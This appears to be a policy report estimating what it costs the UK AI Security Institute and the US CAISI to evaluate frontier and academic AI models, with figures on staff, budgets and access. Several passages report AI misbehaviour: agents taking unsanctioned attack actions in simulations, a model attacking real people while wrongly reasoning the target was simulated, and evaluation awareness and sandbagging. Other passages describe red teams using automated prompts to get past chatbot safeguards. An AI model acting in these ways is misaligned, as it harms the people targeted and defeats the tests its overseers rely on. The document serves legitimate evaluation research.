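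These precautions make the tests less realistic. Mathur reports in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* that AISI ran Zero Energy without internet access, which a real attacker would have. Testers can also simulate everything. For AISI's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026), they used Petri, a tool in which language models simulate the whole scenario, so an agent's attacks reach nobody. GPT-6 Astra took unsanctioned actions more often than two earlier OpenAI models. A simulated network is safer and takes less work to build, but the simulating model can make mistakes that a real network wouldn't.

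Securing the test environment takes much more staff time than money. When AISI looked for weaknesses in its own cloud systems, it spent less than £1,000 on tokens for the whole project, and one model found a serious chain of faults for under £150. But automated source code analysis took more labour than any other method, because it produced so many reports that the most experienced engineers had to pick out the important ones.

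### Finding the model's best performance

When a model fails a task, the testers may have prompted it badly or stopped it too soon. Elicitation is the work of getting a model's best performance through better prompts, more tools, longer runs or further training. Because a model may still be able to do a task it failed, *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (2024) describes test results as a lower bound on ability, meaning that the model can do at least what it did in the tests.

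The number of tokens a model is allowed to use can change its score considerably. McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026), in *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, gave six models far more tokens than the usual published tests allow. The models could also submit answers repeatedly and summarise their earlier work when their memory filled up. On FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, raising the limit from 1 million to 10 million tokens added about 12 percentage points to the average score. The gain was similar on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert questions in many subjects. On a medical benchmark and a software-engineering benchmark, the extra tokens added less than half a point.

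Cyber tasks are among the most sensitive to the token budget. About 8% of AISI's tasks were solved only after it raised the limit from 10 million to 50 million tokens. Each doubling of the budget adds about the same number of percentage points to the success rate. In AISI's example, a model succeeds 5% of the time with 2 million tokens and 30% with 50 million. That is 5.4 points per doubling, and at the same pace the model would need about 650 million tokens per attempt to reach 50%.

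Newer models gain more from large budgets than older ones, so a budget that was adequate last year may understate the abilities of a model released this year. Testers can't safely assume that spending more would bring no further gains. McFadyen and colleagues gave each model up to 3,980 attempts on five benchmarks, with limits that add up to about 55 billion tokens. At the price per token of the Zero Energy runs, testing a model that used all 55 billion would cost about $125,000. Most attempts end well before the limit, so the actual cost would be lower.

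More tokens can't replace a tester who knows the subject. A chemist may see that a model failed because it lacked a database, or that it gave a correct answer in a form the scorer didn't accept. AISI also tests for chemical and biological misuse, autonomous agents, safeguards and effects on society, and each requires its own experts. Cyber evaluations have the best-documented costs, but they are only part of a full evaluation.

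### Attacking the safeguards and studying people

Red-teaming means attacking a system to find its weaknesses. A red team at AISI tries to make a model with its safeguards switched on do what its developer has trained it to refuse. The New York Times watched four experts work on a chatbot that declined to explain how to make anthrax. They used an algorithm to send it thousands of prompts until it complied. In 2026, the same red team needed about six hours to get hacking advice from OpenAI's newest ChatGPT model.

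Six hours is only the time it took to find a successful attack. A complete assessment takes longer, because the developer also needs to know how many other attacks would work and how reliably they produce something dangerous. Testing safeguards would matter much less for most models trained on public compute. Testers would do better to assume that someone will fine-tune the safeguards away once a university publishes the weights. They would then have to ask how much more dangerous further fine-tuning could make the model.

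Automated tests can't measure risks that depend on how people respond to a model. To learn whether a chatbot changes political opinions, researchers have to let people talk to it. AISI has published large experiments of this kind in *Science*. To measure uplift, researchers give some novices the model and others only ordinary resources, then compare how many in each group complete a task.

Studies like these need many participants. If 20% of novices succeed without the model, researchers need about 80 people in each group to detect a rise to 40%, using the usual statistical standards (a 5% false-alarm rate and an 80% chance of finding a real effect). To detect a rise to 25%, they need about 1,100 in each group. A laboratory version would also need supervision, safe substitute materials and ethical approval. No institute could run such a study for every model, so institutes would have to apply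 the findings from one model to others of similar ability.

### Analysis, report and retest

Testing agents produces long transcripts that someone has to read. The 12 GPT-6.2 Astra runs processed nearly 900 million tokens. Even if only 1% of that was new text, the transcripts would fill a few dozen long books. After the July incident, AISI staff combined automated scanning with expert reading of all 122 runs. They have since released Transect, an open-source tool that helps evaluators follow an agent's work and decide which parts to examine closely.

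The testers then report their findings to the developer, whose engineers try to fix the weaknesses and tell the institute what they have changed. AISI can work quickly when its tests are ready. It published its cyber findings on Mythos Preview six days after Anthropic announced the model, though its staff had probably started testing before then.

A fix creates a new version of the model, and the old results may not apply to it. Developers also update models for other reasons. When AISI tested a later version of Mythos Preview on The Last Ones, it finished in 6 of 10 attempts, compared with 3 of 10 for the earlier version, according to The Decoder. That difference could be chance, because two models that both succeed about 45% of the time would show a gap at least that large in roughly a quarter of such comparisons. Reliably distinguishing a 30% success rate from a 60% one takes about 40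 attempts per version. At 100 million tokens per attempt and the Zero Energy price, those attempts would cost about $9,000 for one version on one range.

### What screening would miss

An institute could screen a model in Inspect much more cheaply by giving it one attempt at each of the 71 capture-the-flag tasks, with a limit of 2 million tokens per attempt. This would use at most 142 million tokens, which would cost about $330 at the Zero Energy price. The full protocol allows 125 times as many tokens.

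The saving makes the results less reliable on the hardest tasks, which models tend to solve late or only occasionally. A model that solves a task one time in five has an 80% chance of failing a single attempt and a 33% chance of failing five in a row. Screening also uses standard prompts and tools, so a model fine-tuned to work with its team's own laboratory software would score too low. The test may not work at all for a model that predicts protein structures.

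Wrongly flagging a harmless model is less dangerous than missing a harmful one, but it wastes time. A model may score high because it learned the public Inspect Evals questions in training, and the institute would then spend weeks on a harmless model. Private questions like DualChem's reduce that risk, but someone has to write them and keep them secret.

For fine-tuned models, a better use of a small budget is to give the new model and its open-weight base the same tasks and the same number of tokens, then compare the results. McFadyen and colleagues recommend matched budgets for comparing generations of models, and the same logic applies here. If a model does no better than its base on dangerous tasks, it has probably added little to the existing risk. The comparison still misses abilities that the tests don't cover, so the testers need to know what data the team used for fine-tuning.

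### Models that recognise a test

Evaluation awareness is a model's ability to tell that it is being tested, which needn't involve anything like human suspicion. Test prompts often have a recognisable style, simulated companies have implausibly tidy computer networks, and training data contains many descriptions of AI evaluations. If a model behaves differently when it detects a test, its test results are a poor guide to its behaviour in use. It might refuse a harmful request that it would otherwise accept, or deliberately underperform, which researchers call sandbagging.

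A pass is weaker evidence of safety if dangerous models can recognise a test and behave well during it. Suppose 10% of models would behave dangerously in use, and a test catches 90% of them without ever failing a safe one. About 1 in 90 of the models that pass would be dangerous. If half of the dangerous models recognise the test and behave well during it, the test catches only 45% of them, and about 1 in 17 of the models that pass would be dangerous.

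The July incident shows that a belief about being tested can also mislead in the opposite direction. The Indian Express' *UK's AI safety institute finds Mythos 5 kept targeting real people* describes AISI's follow-up experiments. Researchers gave Mythos 5 a summary of its actions up to the attack, which they repeatedly edited to make clear that the target was a real person. The model attacked as often as before and justified this by wrongly concluding that the target was simulated, which AISI called motivated reasoning. A model that behaves badly because it takes everything for a test might behave better in ordinary use, or might use the same excuse there, and testers can't tell which from the test result alone.

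Testers can make their scenarios more realistic, compare a model's behaviour with and without signs of a test, and read its written reasoning for remarks about being tested. If they suspect sandbagging, they can train the model on tasks with known answers to bring out ability it is withholding. All these checks require more runs and more expert reading. A model that a doctoral student fine-tuned for a narrow purpose is unlikely to need all of them, though it can inherit evaluation awareness from its base model.

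### Which costs recur

The table gives a rough estimate of the staff time needed for a full evaluation, excluding human studies and building new tests. The figures are assumptions, because published data cover tokens and running times much better than labour.

| Step | Staff-weeks | What makes it cheaper next time |
|---|---|---|
| Access, hosting and security checks | 2–6 | An existing agreement or a familiar base model |
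| Running question sets and agent tasks | 2–6 | Ready-made test environments |
| Elicitation | 4–12 | Prompts and tools that worked on a related model |
| Red-teaming of safeguards | 2–8 | Known attacks, until developers block them |
| Analysis and report | 4–10 | Software that finds suspicious passages |
| Retest of the fixed version | 2–8 | The set-up from the first test |
| Total | 16–50 | |

A team of four would need four to twelve weeks to evaluate one model. According to the New York Times story, AISI staff below senior leadership earn up to £145,000 a year. At that salary, with 46 working weeks a year and an extra 50% for pensions, taxes and support, a staff-week costs about £4,700, so labour for one evaluation would cost between £75,000 and £235,000. The tokens for the capture-the-flag suite and the two cyber ranges would add only about £6,000, though a broad set of tests at the largest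 budgets could bring the token cost much closer to the labour cost. Screening a model might take one to five staff-days, costing roughly £1,000 to £5,000, mostly to get the model running and check surprising scores.

Building tests is expensive, but the institute pays for it only once. By November 2024 AISI had spent thousands of hours on its first test suites. If five people had worked on Zero Energy for its five months, their labour would have cost about £500,000. That is about £170,000 per model for the three models in the December report, and it would be about £17,000 per model for thirty. Once frontier models solve a range every time, it is no longer useful for testing them, but it can still be useful for testing weaker models. Most models trained on public compute are weaker, so AISI could reuse its retired tests on university models at little extra cost.

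Elicitation should also take less work when many projects start from the same base, because prompts and tools that work on one fine-tuned version will usually work on the next. The two institutes can share the work, as they did in 2024 when they jointly tested an upgraded version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet before its release. But for every model, they still have to run the tests, read the transcripts, retest the fixed version and check that the containment is still strong enough. AISI had judged open internet access an acceptable risk with earlier generations of models, and it admitted after July that it had been too slow to revisit that judgement.

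## What can the UK AI Security Institute handle?

AISI can repeat that work only as often as its staff, budget and access to models allow. The public figures for its staff and money seem inconsistent, partly because they cover different things.

### Staff and budget

AISI's website claims "100+ technical staff" and lists separate policy, operations and strategy teams, so the whole institute likely has more than 100 people. The New York Times story in The Star gives roughly 100 employees, but the newspaper probably counted only technical staff or rounded down.

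The government's June 2025 spending review gave AISI £240 million. Civil Service World's *Spending Review* reports that the money is part of a £2 billion AI plan, which Highways Magazine says runs from 2026-27 to 2029-30. Over those four years, £240 million averages £60 million a year, but Mint put AISI's annual budget at about £66 million in September 2026. The government may not have spread the money evenly, or the £66 million may date from before the settlement began.

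The New York Times gave a larger total, £360 million, without saying which years it covers. If that total is the £240 million plus everything AISI had received before, its earlier funding came to about £120 million. The government promised AISI another £120 million in October 2026, which also adds up to £360 million with the £240 million, but this is a coincidence because the newspaper published its total in May, before that promise.

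Chancellor John Healey announced the new £120 million for AISI on 24 October and confirmed it in his Budget on 28 October, according to Professional Security's *Budget comments* (2026). HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain's ambitious plan for AI* (2026) says it will pay for testing, research and technical standards. *Budget Bytes* (2026), from the technology trade association techUK, treats it as new money. None of these sources says how many years the money covers. The same package gives the AI Economics Institute £23 million over three years. If AISI's £120 million also covers three years, it adds £40 million a year and brings the annual budget to about £100 million. Over five years, it would add only £24 million a year.

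Salaries are probably less than half of the current £66 million budget. At an average of £110,000, plus 50% for overheads, 100 people cost £16.5 million a year, a quarter of the budget. If the other teams bring the total to 150 people, they cost about £25 million. The rest has to cover computing, outside contractors, studies with human participants and grants. One grant scheme, the Alignment Project, began in 2025 with about £15 million from AISI and its partners for outside research on keeping AI systems under human control.

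### How many models AISI tests

The AI Security Institute (AISI) has evaluated frontier models since November 2023, according to its *Frontier AI Trends Report*. It keeps much of its work private, so a count of its evaluations from public sources is a minimum.

Those sources name eight models from three developers between April and December 2026. AISI published its cyber results for Anthropic's Mythos Preview in April. Meserole (2026), in testimony published by the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, cites AISI's evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5.5, dated 30 April. Hansard's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) records a minister telling the Lords on 16 June that AISI had used early access to two Anthropic models, Mythos and Fable, to identify risks before their release. AISI ran GPT-5.6 Sol in July and GPT-6 Astra around the end of August. It was testing Google's Gemini 4 Argon in October, and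 it published results for GPT-6.2 Astra in December.

Eight models in nine months is about eleven a year. The true number could be higher, because the count leaves out unpublished tests and the open-weight and older models that AISI ran for comparison. The number of full evaluations could be lower, because AISI's published results for several of the eight cover only hacking, and the minister's statement about Fable doesn't show how thorough that test was. A reasonable working estimate is 10 to 20 full evaluations a year, with better evidence for the lower end.

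Eleven evaluations at 16 to 50 staff-weeks each would take 176 to 550 staff-weeks. A hundred technical staff working 46 weeks a year supply 4,600 staff-weeks, so the evaluations would use 4% to 12% of their time. Twenty evaluations at 50 staff-weeks each would use 22%.

In theory, AISI could test far more models, completing between 46 and 140 full evaluations a year if half of its technical staff did nothing else. But it couldn't easily move that many people, because someone who studies political persuasion can't take over a chemistry evaluation. It also needs staff to build new tests, since its *Frontier AI Trends Report* found that performance in some areas was doubling every eight months. Extra staff also would not have prevented the nine-week pause in its riskiest cyber tests after the July incident.

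### Other demands on its time

AISI does not appear to publish how it divides staff or money between testing, research, grants and advice to government. Its testing teams do several jobs. AISI's *Technical Programme Manager, Cyber & Autonomous Systems* (2026), an August 2026 advertisement for a team manager, describes a small team that tests frontier and open-weight models, builds cyber ranges, and works with developers, the National Cyber Security Centre and the British and American governments. AISI expects the team to deliver more complex research and evaluations within a year.

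The prime minister, Andy Burnham, has since added to the list. In 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand*, published after he appeared before a parliamentary committee on 30 November, he offered AISI's expertise to other countries and its evaluations to AI companies. AISI was also to publish details of new international standards before the next G20 meeting, in Miami. He had asked it to release, that afternoon, a letter briefing him on the risks. The letter warned that AI could advance faster than people's ability to oversee and control it, according to The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action*. Since October, AISI has also been working with the National Cyber Security Centre on how to respond to incidents involving AI agents.

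The Budget may relieve AISI of some of this work. It gave £40 million to a new National Agentic Security Unit, which will investigate and respond to such incidents, and £100 million to an AI Biosecurity Lab. But both will probably want to hire the same kinds of specialist as AISI.

Two letters from parliamentary committees show some of the strain. *Business and Trade Committee meeting* (Byrne, 2026) is a letter of 7 September from the committee's chair, Liam Byrne, to AISI's director, Henry de Zoete. The committee had asked in July for a meeting for its inquiry into AI and the future of the workforce. AISI did not confirm the request for almost two months, then proposed a date when Parliament was in recess. Byrne asked for a reply by 15 September. De Zoete wrote to him that month, but the press accounts of his letter deal with AISI's access to models and don't mention a date for the meeting.

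The other letter, the House of Commons' *AI safety and ARIA governance* (2026), went to the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, on 4 September. Chi Onwurah, who chairs the Commons science committee, asked whether developers test their models thoroughly enough before release and whether voluntary commitments are still sufficient. She wanted a reply by 18 September and planned to publish it, but none appears to be public. On 12 October the government said it would look at how serious AI incidents and near misses could be reported, which answers part of one of her questions.

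The unanswered meeting request is weak evidence of a staff shortage. AISI received it in the month when ministers abolished its parent department and AISI's own agents attacked real people, so even a better-staffed institute might have been slow to reply. But it does show that routine requests can wait during an emergency. Checking hundreds of academic models would also be routine work, which AISI could easily postpone.

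### What more money would not change

AISI's pay scale limits whom it can hire. Most offers fall between £65,000 and £145,000, and at the top level nearly half the salary is a technical allowance added to a civil service base of £74,605. AISI pays pension contributions of 28.97%, but only on the base. Many of its staff turned down packages worth millions of dollars at AI companies, according to the New York Times. AISI depends on people willing to do that, so it can't simply double its staff when its budget doubles. New staff also need security clearance, for which they should normally have lived in Britain for the past five years.

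AISI has no regulatory power. In October 2025 a member of the Lords asked whether the government planned to give it binding regulatory functions. The minister's answer, on the UK Parliament record, began by describing a commitment to research on the most serious risks. If AISI found a dangerous model on the AIRR, it could tell the developer and ministers, but only the bodies that allocate the compute could withhold it.

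A larger budget would not make companies disclose how they trained their models. For models trained on public compute, the allocation agreement could require the team to hand over its training records. Testing would then be cheaper because the institute's staff would know which dangerous abilities to look for.

Its independence has limits too. Ian Hogarth, the chair, sold his stake in Anthropic when he joined, which removed one conflict. Jade Leung, the chief technology officer, also advises the prime minister on AI, which gets findings to ministers quickly but also brings AISI closer to politics. The companies it examines can end its access, which is a harder problem. AISI has found major safety gaps in every leading model it has tested and has published embarrassing results, so it does not seem to be holding back criticism. But outsiders can't check the results it shares only with companies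 and government agencies.

### The interruption of access in 2026

Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 on 1 September 2026 without giving AISI access to test it. ITPro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body* says this was the first time Anthropic had left AISI out of its pre-release testing. In June the United States had temporarily barred foreign users from Mythos 5 and Fable 5. In his letter to Byrne, de Zoete pointed out that Anthropic had treated all foreign organisations alike and that AISI had tested GPT-6 Astra before its release.

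Later that month, Politico reported that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to give AISI their new models until American authorities had tested them. The request came from the Office of the National Cyber Director, according to Mint's *White House wants US government review of OpenAI, Anthropic’s new AI models*. An American official told Politico that this was the policy for every new frontier model. A British official confirmed the report to Bloomberg, whose story Business Standard ran as *Donald Trump tells OpenAI, Anthropic to withhold models from UK agency*.

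Accounts differ on how far the restriction went. Politico described a request for an American review first, which would delay AISI's tests but not prevent them. Muncaster (2026) wrote in *UK Government Announces Sweeping New AI Security Plans* that the Trump administration had blocked access for all foreign testing bodies. British ministers never confirmed any wider loss of access, according to The Indian Express.

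On 12 October Narayan announced that AISI was evaluating the latest generation of models. The Tribune's *Build machines that serve us* reports that he said Britain had worked with the US government and the developers to "retain access", and that he credited talks at the United Nations and a gathering of AI executives at Dumfries House in Scotland. Bloomberg called it a reversal of American policy in a story NDTV Profit ran as *UK To Evaluate AI Models Before Release, Reversing Trump Policy*. When Bloomberg's reporter asked whether the arrangement would last, Narayan said that a country relying on other people's technology had to be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome."

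The announcement did not prove that everything was back to normal, because the one model Narayan named came from Google, which was not one of the two companies in the reported request. The December results for GPT-6.2 Astra show that OpenAI was cooperating again, because AISI tested that model with its cyber safeguards switched off. AISI does not appear to have published comparable results for Mythos 5.1 or for Claude Opus 5.5, which Anthropic released on 22 September.

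AISI's own pause after the July incident lasted until about 1 October, so in September it would have had trouble running its hardest cyber tests on a new Anthropic model even if it had received one.

### AISI and the AI Research Resource

AISI does not appear to have a formal role in testing models trained on the AIRR. But the remit of its cyber and autonomous systems team covers open-weight models, so its staff could download and test an AIRR project's model once the researchers had published it. To test it before then, AISI would need the researchers' consent or a clause in the allocation agreement.

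AISI also has priority access to the AIRR, but it does not appear to publish how many hours it uses or what for. In the job advertisement, AISI promises "ample compute" without naming the source. Its staff need few processors to test a commercial model that runs on the developer's servers, but many more to run large open-weight models themselves, fine-tune them to bring out hidden abilities or study their internal workings.

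This access would help AISI test other users' models. Each node, the basic unit of Isambard-AI, has four Grace Hopper chips with 96 gigabytes of fast memory each. The largest version of Apertus would fit on one node, so AISI could test a model of that size on the machine that trained it without copying the weights elsewhere. But after July it could hardly run a capable hacking agent on a computer that hundreds of researchers share unless the operators first isolated a group of nodes from the other users and from the internet.

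Onwurah's letter describes Narayan as a minister in both the Cabinet Office and the new business department, the two departments that would have to agree on a testing condition.

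## What can the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation handle?

CAISI does much the same work as AISI with a fraction of the money and probably about a third of the staff. Published figures for its annual budget range from $10 million to $100 million, but some are for money it already has and others are amounts proposed by the president or members of Congress.

### The budget

Congress gave CAISI $10 million for fiscal 2026, which ended on 30 September 2026. It received the same amount in each of the two previous years, according to FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers*. Transformer's July article *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* puts the 2026 total at about $15 million because it adds half of a $10 million loan, spread over two years, from the Technology Modernization Fund. The fund pays for technology projects at federal agencies and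 usually expects them to repay at least part of the money, so the loan may reduce what CAISI can spend later.

In *NIST Budget Update*, NIST officials Gates and Szakal (2026) presented the president's request to raise CAISI's funding from $11 million to $28 million in fiscal 2027. The $11 million is $1 million more than the appropriation, and their slides do not explain the difference. NIST may have added the extra $1 million from its general funds.

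| Amount a year | What it is |
|---|---|
| $10 million | Appropriation for fiscal 2026 |
| $11 million | Starting figure in NIST's budget slides |
| About $15 million | The 2026 appropriation plus half of the loan |
| $20 million | Amount a House bill would authorise from fiscal 2027 |
| $28 million | President's request for fiscal 2027 |

The president's request was only partway through Congress by June. The House's draft gave NIST's laboratories $725.4 million, close to the $729.2 million requested, but didn't show CAISI's share. The House's total is 14% less than the laboratories received in 2026, so an extra $17 million for CAISI would mean deeper cuts elsewhere in NIST. The Senate had yet to produce its version, and no final figure appears to have been published. On 8 November, more than five weeks into the new budget year, the Associated Press story on ABC News still gave CAISI's allocation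 as $10 million a year.

That story put CAISI's budget at about one-eighth of AISI's, while Transformer reported that AISI had almost six times CAISI's funding. The loan explains the difference. At $1.33 to the pound, AISI's £60 million to £66 million is $80 million to $88 million, about eight times $10 million and almost six times $15 million.

### The staff

A reasonable estimate of CAISI's headcount is 30 to 40, though NIST doesn't appear to publish a figure. Transformer reported that AISI had more than three times as many staff as CAISI, so if AISI employs 100 to 150 people, CAISI has at most 33 to 50. CAISI's budget makes the lower half of that range more likely. At an average salary of $170,000 plus 50% for overheads, each employee costs $255,000 a year, so the whole $10 million appropriation would pay for 39 people.

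The number of staff may have fallen since July, because the Associated Press reported departures. NIST's *Careers at CAISI*, last updated on 30 September, lists six teams, none of which is hiring. If 35 people were spread evenly, each team would have about six. One team covers chemistry and biology, including models that predict and design biological molecules. CAISI therefore has some of the specialists it would need to judge scientific models trained on public supercomputers, but only a handful.

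Hiring is difficult even when CAISI has the money. Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, told a House hearing in July that people who can test AI models could easily earn more in the private sector. He suggested recruiting them for "tours of duty", which would bring in good people but also mean frequent turnover. CAISI employs only US citizens and expects them to work in its Washington or San Francisco office. It has still attracted some well-known researchers, including Paul Christiano, who once led OpenAI's work on aligning language models with human intentions and now heads AI safety at CAISI.

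### What forty evaluations amount to

NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, published on 5 May 2026, is the best public evidence of how quickly CAISI completes evaluations. It reports more than 40 completed evaluations, including some of advanced models that were still unreleased. CAISI's first testing agreements, with OpenAI and Anthropic, date from August 2024, according to MeriTalk. Forty evaluations in the 21 months from then to May 2026 is about 23 a year. Counting from February 2024 would lower the rate to about 18 a year.

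The 40 were probably not all full evaluations. The announcement groups tests before release with assessments after release "and other research", and the total seems to cover all three. A March presentation, NIST (2026), lists four kinds of work: automated tests of general ability, national security evaluations, rapid evaluations of Chinese models, and attempts to attack AI agents. NIST does not appear to have published a breakdown of the 40 by type or country.

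At least two of CAISI's evaluations concerned Chinese models that were already public. A letter from Senator Budd's office (2026) cites the evaluations of DeepSeek models that CAISI published in September 2025 and May 2026. The true number is probably higher, since CAISI can download an open-weight model at any time. It also runs American models already on sale to compare them with Chinese ones. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) gives scores for five models, four of which are included for comparison. If CAISI counts every model it runs, one report could add several evaluations to the total.

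CAISI finished testing GLM-5.2 on 8 July, 22 days after its release, and announced the findings on 17 July (CAISI, 2026). Its staff downloaded the weights and ran them on CAISI's own cloud servers. To check their setup, they reproduced two of Z.ai's published scores. For the mathematics tests they used a prompt from Z.ai, and without it the scores were 5% to 10% lower. A university's model would need the same preparation, but the research group that built it might not have published any scores or recommended a prompt.

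The assessment used nine benchmarks of general and hacking ability. On SWE-bench Verified, a public set of software problems, GLM-5.2 scored 75% and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 81%. On PortBench, a private test in which a model rewrites a program in another programming language, GLM-5.2 scored 42% and GPT-5.5 scored 78%. The private result is probably the better guide, because GLM-5.2 may have learned the public problems. CAISI wrote PortBench itself, which takes staff time, and a small centre has little to spare.

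CAISI also tested GLM-5.2's safeguards. The model refused most of 30 plainly malicious hacking requests, but it never refused in 10 longer tasks that involved writing code to exploit a software flaw. Z.ai's claims did not cover safeguards, so only CAISI's own tests could supply this information.

The published report leaves out several parts of a full evaluation. It describes no simulated network for the model to attack and no study with human participants. The biology safeguard test measured how often the model answered sensitive questions and in how much detail, but not whether the answers were correct. CAISI also didn't test a version of the model with its own safeguards removed, although it warned that users of open-weight models can remove them.

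If six people worked full time on GLM-5.2, the assessment took about 19 staff-weeks, near the bottom of the estimated range of 16 to 50 for a full evaluation. If 20 of CAISI's staff test models, they supply 920 staff-weeks a year, and 23 full evaluations would take between 370 and 1,150. The lower figure is 40% of the testers' time, and the upper figure is more than they have. Many of CAISI's 40 evaluations were therefore probably lighter. If between a quarter and two-thirds were full evaluations, CAISI completes roughly 6 to 15 of those a year, plus a similar number of shorter tests.

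Item response theory could help CAISI test more models with the same staff. This statistical method from educational testing estimates how difficult each task is and how able each model is. Once testers know how difficult the tasks are, they can give a new model only some of them and estimate its score on the rest. CAISI did this for DeepSeek V4 Pro, estimating its score of 32% on 285 hacking challenges from a subset of them. The method would suit screening many similar fine-tuned models, provided none had an unusual skill that the chosen tasks missed.

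### Help from other agencies and from outside government

CAISI chairs a taskforce called Testing Risks of AI for National Security (TRAINS). According to NIST's March presentation, its members come from the Departments of Energy, War and Homeland Security, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the National Institutes of Health. Homeland Security's delegation includes the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which protects civilian networks. Evaluators from these agencies can take part in CAISI's tests, which gives a centre of a few dozen people access to experts it couldn't afford to hire. But they have other jobs, so CAISI cannot count on them for routine testing.

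The National Science Foundation is not on the March list of members, so CAISI would need a new arrangement with it before testing models from NAIRR projects. The Department of Energy is already a member, so CAISI could work through that membership if the department made testing a condition of using its supercomputers.

CAISI has agreements with five developers. Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026) called the May agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI a sharp change for an administration that had favoured rapid innovation without guardrails. CAISI has also renegotiated its earlier agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic to match the administration's priorities. Developers often give it versions of their models with safeguards reduced or removed. The agreements can also exempt CAISI staff from terms of service that forbid attacking the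 models.

The new agreements allow testing in classified facilities, but NIST's description of CAISI's duties gives it the lead only in unclassified evaluations. Other agencies probably do much of the classified testing, which may explain why CAISI gets less public credit than AISI. Transformer notes that OpenAI's published safety account of GPT-5.6 and Anthropic's account of Mythos and Fable list several weaknesses that AISI found and none that CAISI found. CAISI may have reported its findings privately or found fewer weaknesses.

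Outside organisations supply CAISI with tests. It has research or data agreements with groups such as METR, which measures how well AI agents complete long tasks, and SecureBio, which works on biological threats. These agreements give it access to private benchmarks and let it share improved versions. CAISI has also used public material from universities, including for the two main hacking benchmarks in the GLM-5.2 assessment. One came from researchers at Carnegie Mellon, and CAISI drew the other from an Arizona State University training platform. Partners like these can save CAISI months of work building tests.

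### Three directors in four months

In April 2026 the White House removed Collin Burns, a former Anthropic researcher, four days after he became CAISI's director. Transformer attributes the decision partly to the administration's hostility to Anthropic. His successor, Chris Fall, resigned in July after three months, and the Commerce Department gave no reason, according to Quartz (2026). CyberScoop reported that NIST's director, Arvind Raman, would be CAISI's acting director. The department promised to name a permanent director within weeks, but the post was still vacant in November.

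Raman also runs the rest of NIST, which he joined only in June. An acting director can keep existing tests going, but may be reluctant to negotiate new duties with the National Science Foundation or commit money to a testing service for universities. The vacancy probably makes recruitment harder too, since a researcher considering a government salary would want to know who will be in charge.

### The halt to publication

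In June the administration told CAISI to pause its public reports on AI models. Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time* cites a Wall Street Journal report that the pause would last while officials implemented the president's latest executive order on AI. On 26 June, Republican senator Ted Budd asked the White House to let CAISI publish its research as far as possible. He argued that CAISI's findings on DeepSeek had helped businesses avoid unsafe models and that published work was useful to other researchers.

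The GLM-5.2 assessment appeared on 17 July despite the pause. Officials may have made an exception for Chinese models, which the administration wants CAISI to compare with American ones. In late November, that assessment was still the latest news on CAISI's home page. Scale AI's DualChem benchmark came out of a partnership with CAISI after the pause began, but Scale published it.

Without regular reports, outsiders can't tell whether CAISI is still testing at the rate it had reached by May. Requiring tests as a condition of using public compute would also be less useful if CAISI didn't publish the results. Researchers who start from the same open-weight model couldn't learn from each other's tests, and would send CAISI models with weaknesses it had already found.

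### The June executive order

The order that led to the pause, which the president signed on 2 June 2026, gave other agencies the lead in an important part of frontier testing. The Treasury, the NSA and CISA were to develop a classified process for measuring how well AI models can hack. The order requires them only to consult NIST and several White House officials, and it does not mention CAISI. The director of the NSA decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models".

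Under the order's voluntary framework, developers can give the government access to such models for up to 30 days before releasing them to other trusted partners. A full evaluation would take a team of four between four and twelve weeks, so only the quickest would finish within the 30 days. The GLM-5.2 assessment would have done so with eight days to spare. The order also cannot be read as creating a mandatory licence or clearance for new models, but a condition attached to an optional subsidy would not be either of these.

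The order may reduce CAISI's workload. The NSA has far more hacking experts than CAISI, and if it tests the most capable models, CAISI's cyber team could spend its time on other models. The order does not cover chemical and biological risks, so testing for those would presumably stay with CAISI. Hardly any university model would reach the NSA's threshold, so if any federal agency tested a university model, it would probably be CAISI.

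The risk for CAISI is that developers and officials come to treat the NSA's result as the one that counts. Budd wanted the two bodies to work together, and Transformer reported that CAISI was going to play a "crucial" part in the voluntary standards. But CAISI seems to have had little influence on the biggest decision of the summer, when the administration restricted access to Anthropic's new model in June. CAISI apparently tested the model days earlier, and Fall received a briefing on what it could do, but other officials and business leaders with the president's ear settled the matter.

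### Closer to the White House

CAISI's informal reporting to a White House office, which the Associated Press revealed in November, could affect its capacity as well as its independence. If the plan to move three senior officials to that office went ahead, CAISI would lose the daily attention of up to a tenth of its staff, presumably including people who decide which models to test.

Critics worry that officials could soften or suppress findings that embarrass the industry. Amos Toh of the Brennan Center for Justice, a legal research institute, told the Associated Press that the administration is treating model safety as a national security matter that calls for secrecy. He fears this will push aside consumer protection, privacy and civil rights. An academic model is more likely to raise problems in those areas than to threaten national security, so such a shift would make testing public-compute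 projects an even lower priority.

Others argue that being close to the president could bring CAISI more prominence and money. Kratsios, to whom the transferred officials would partly report, has told Congress that CAISI could use more resources, and the president's budget request would more than double its funding. But Congress has to provide the money, and the administration made the request months before the reporting arrangement became public. The White House has also used its influence to remove a director and restrict publication, so closer ties would not necessarily give CAISI's experts more say.

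### A bill to give CAISI legal status

A commerce secretary created CAISI in its present form, and a later secretary could close it or give it different work. On 25 June the House science committee voted unanimously for a bill that would establish it in law. Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026) reports that the bill would authorise $20 million a year from fiscal 2027 to 2032 and rename it the Center for AI Security and Innovation.

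An authorisation only permits Congress to spend the money, and a separate spending bill has to provide it. The $20 million is also less than the $28 million the president requested. According to Transformer, a House rule prevented the committee from exceeding the Appropriations Committee's ceiling. The bill's sponsor, Jay Obernolte, offered an amendment to authorise $100 million a year but withdrew it, saying that nobody could yet know exactly how much CAISI needed.

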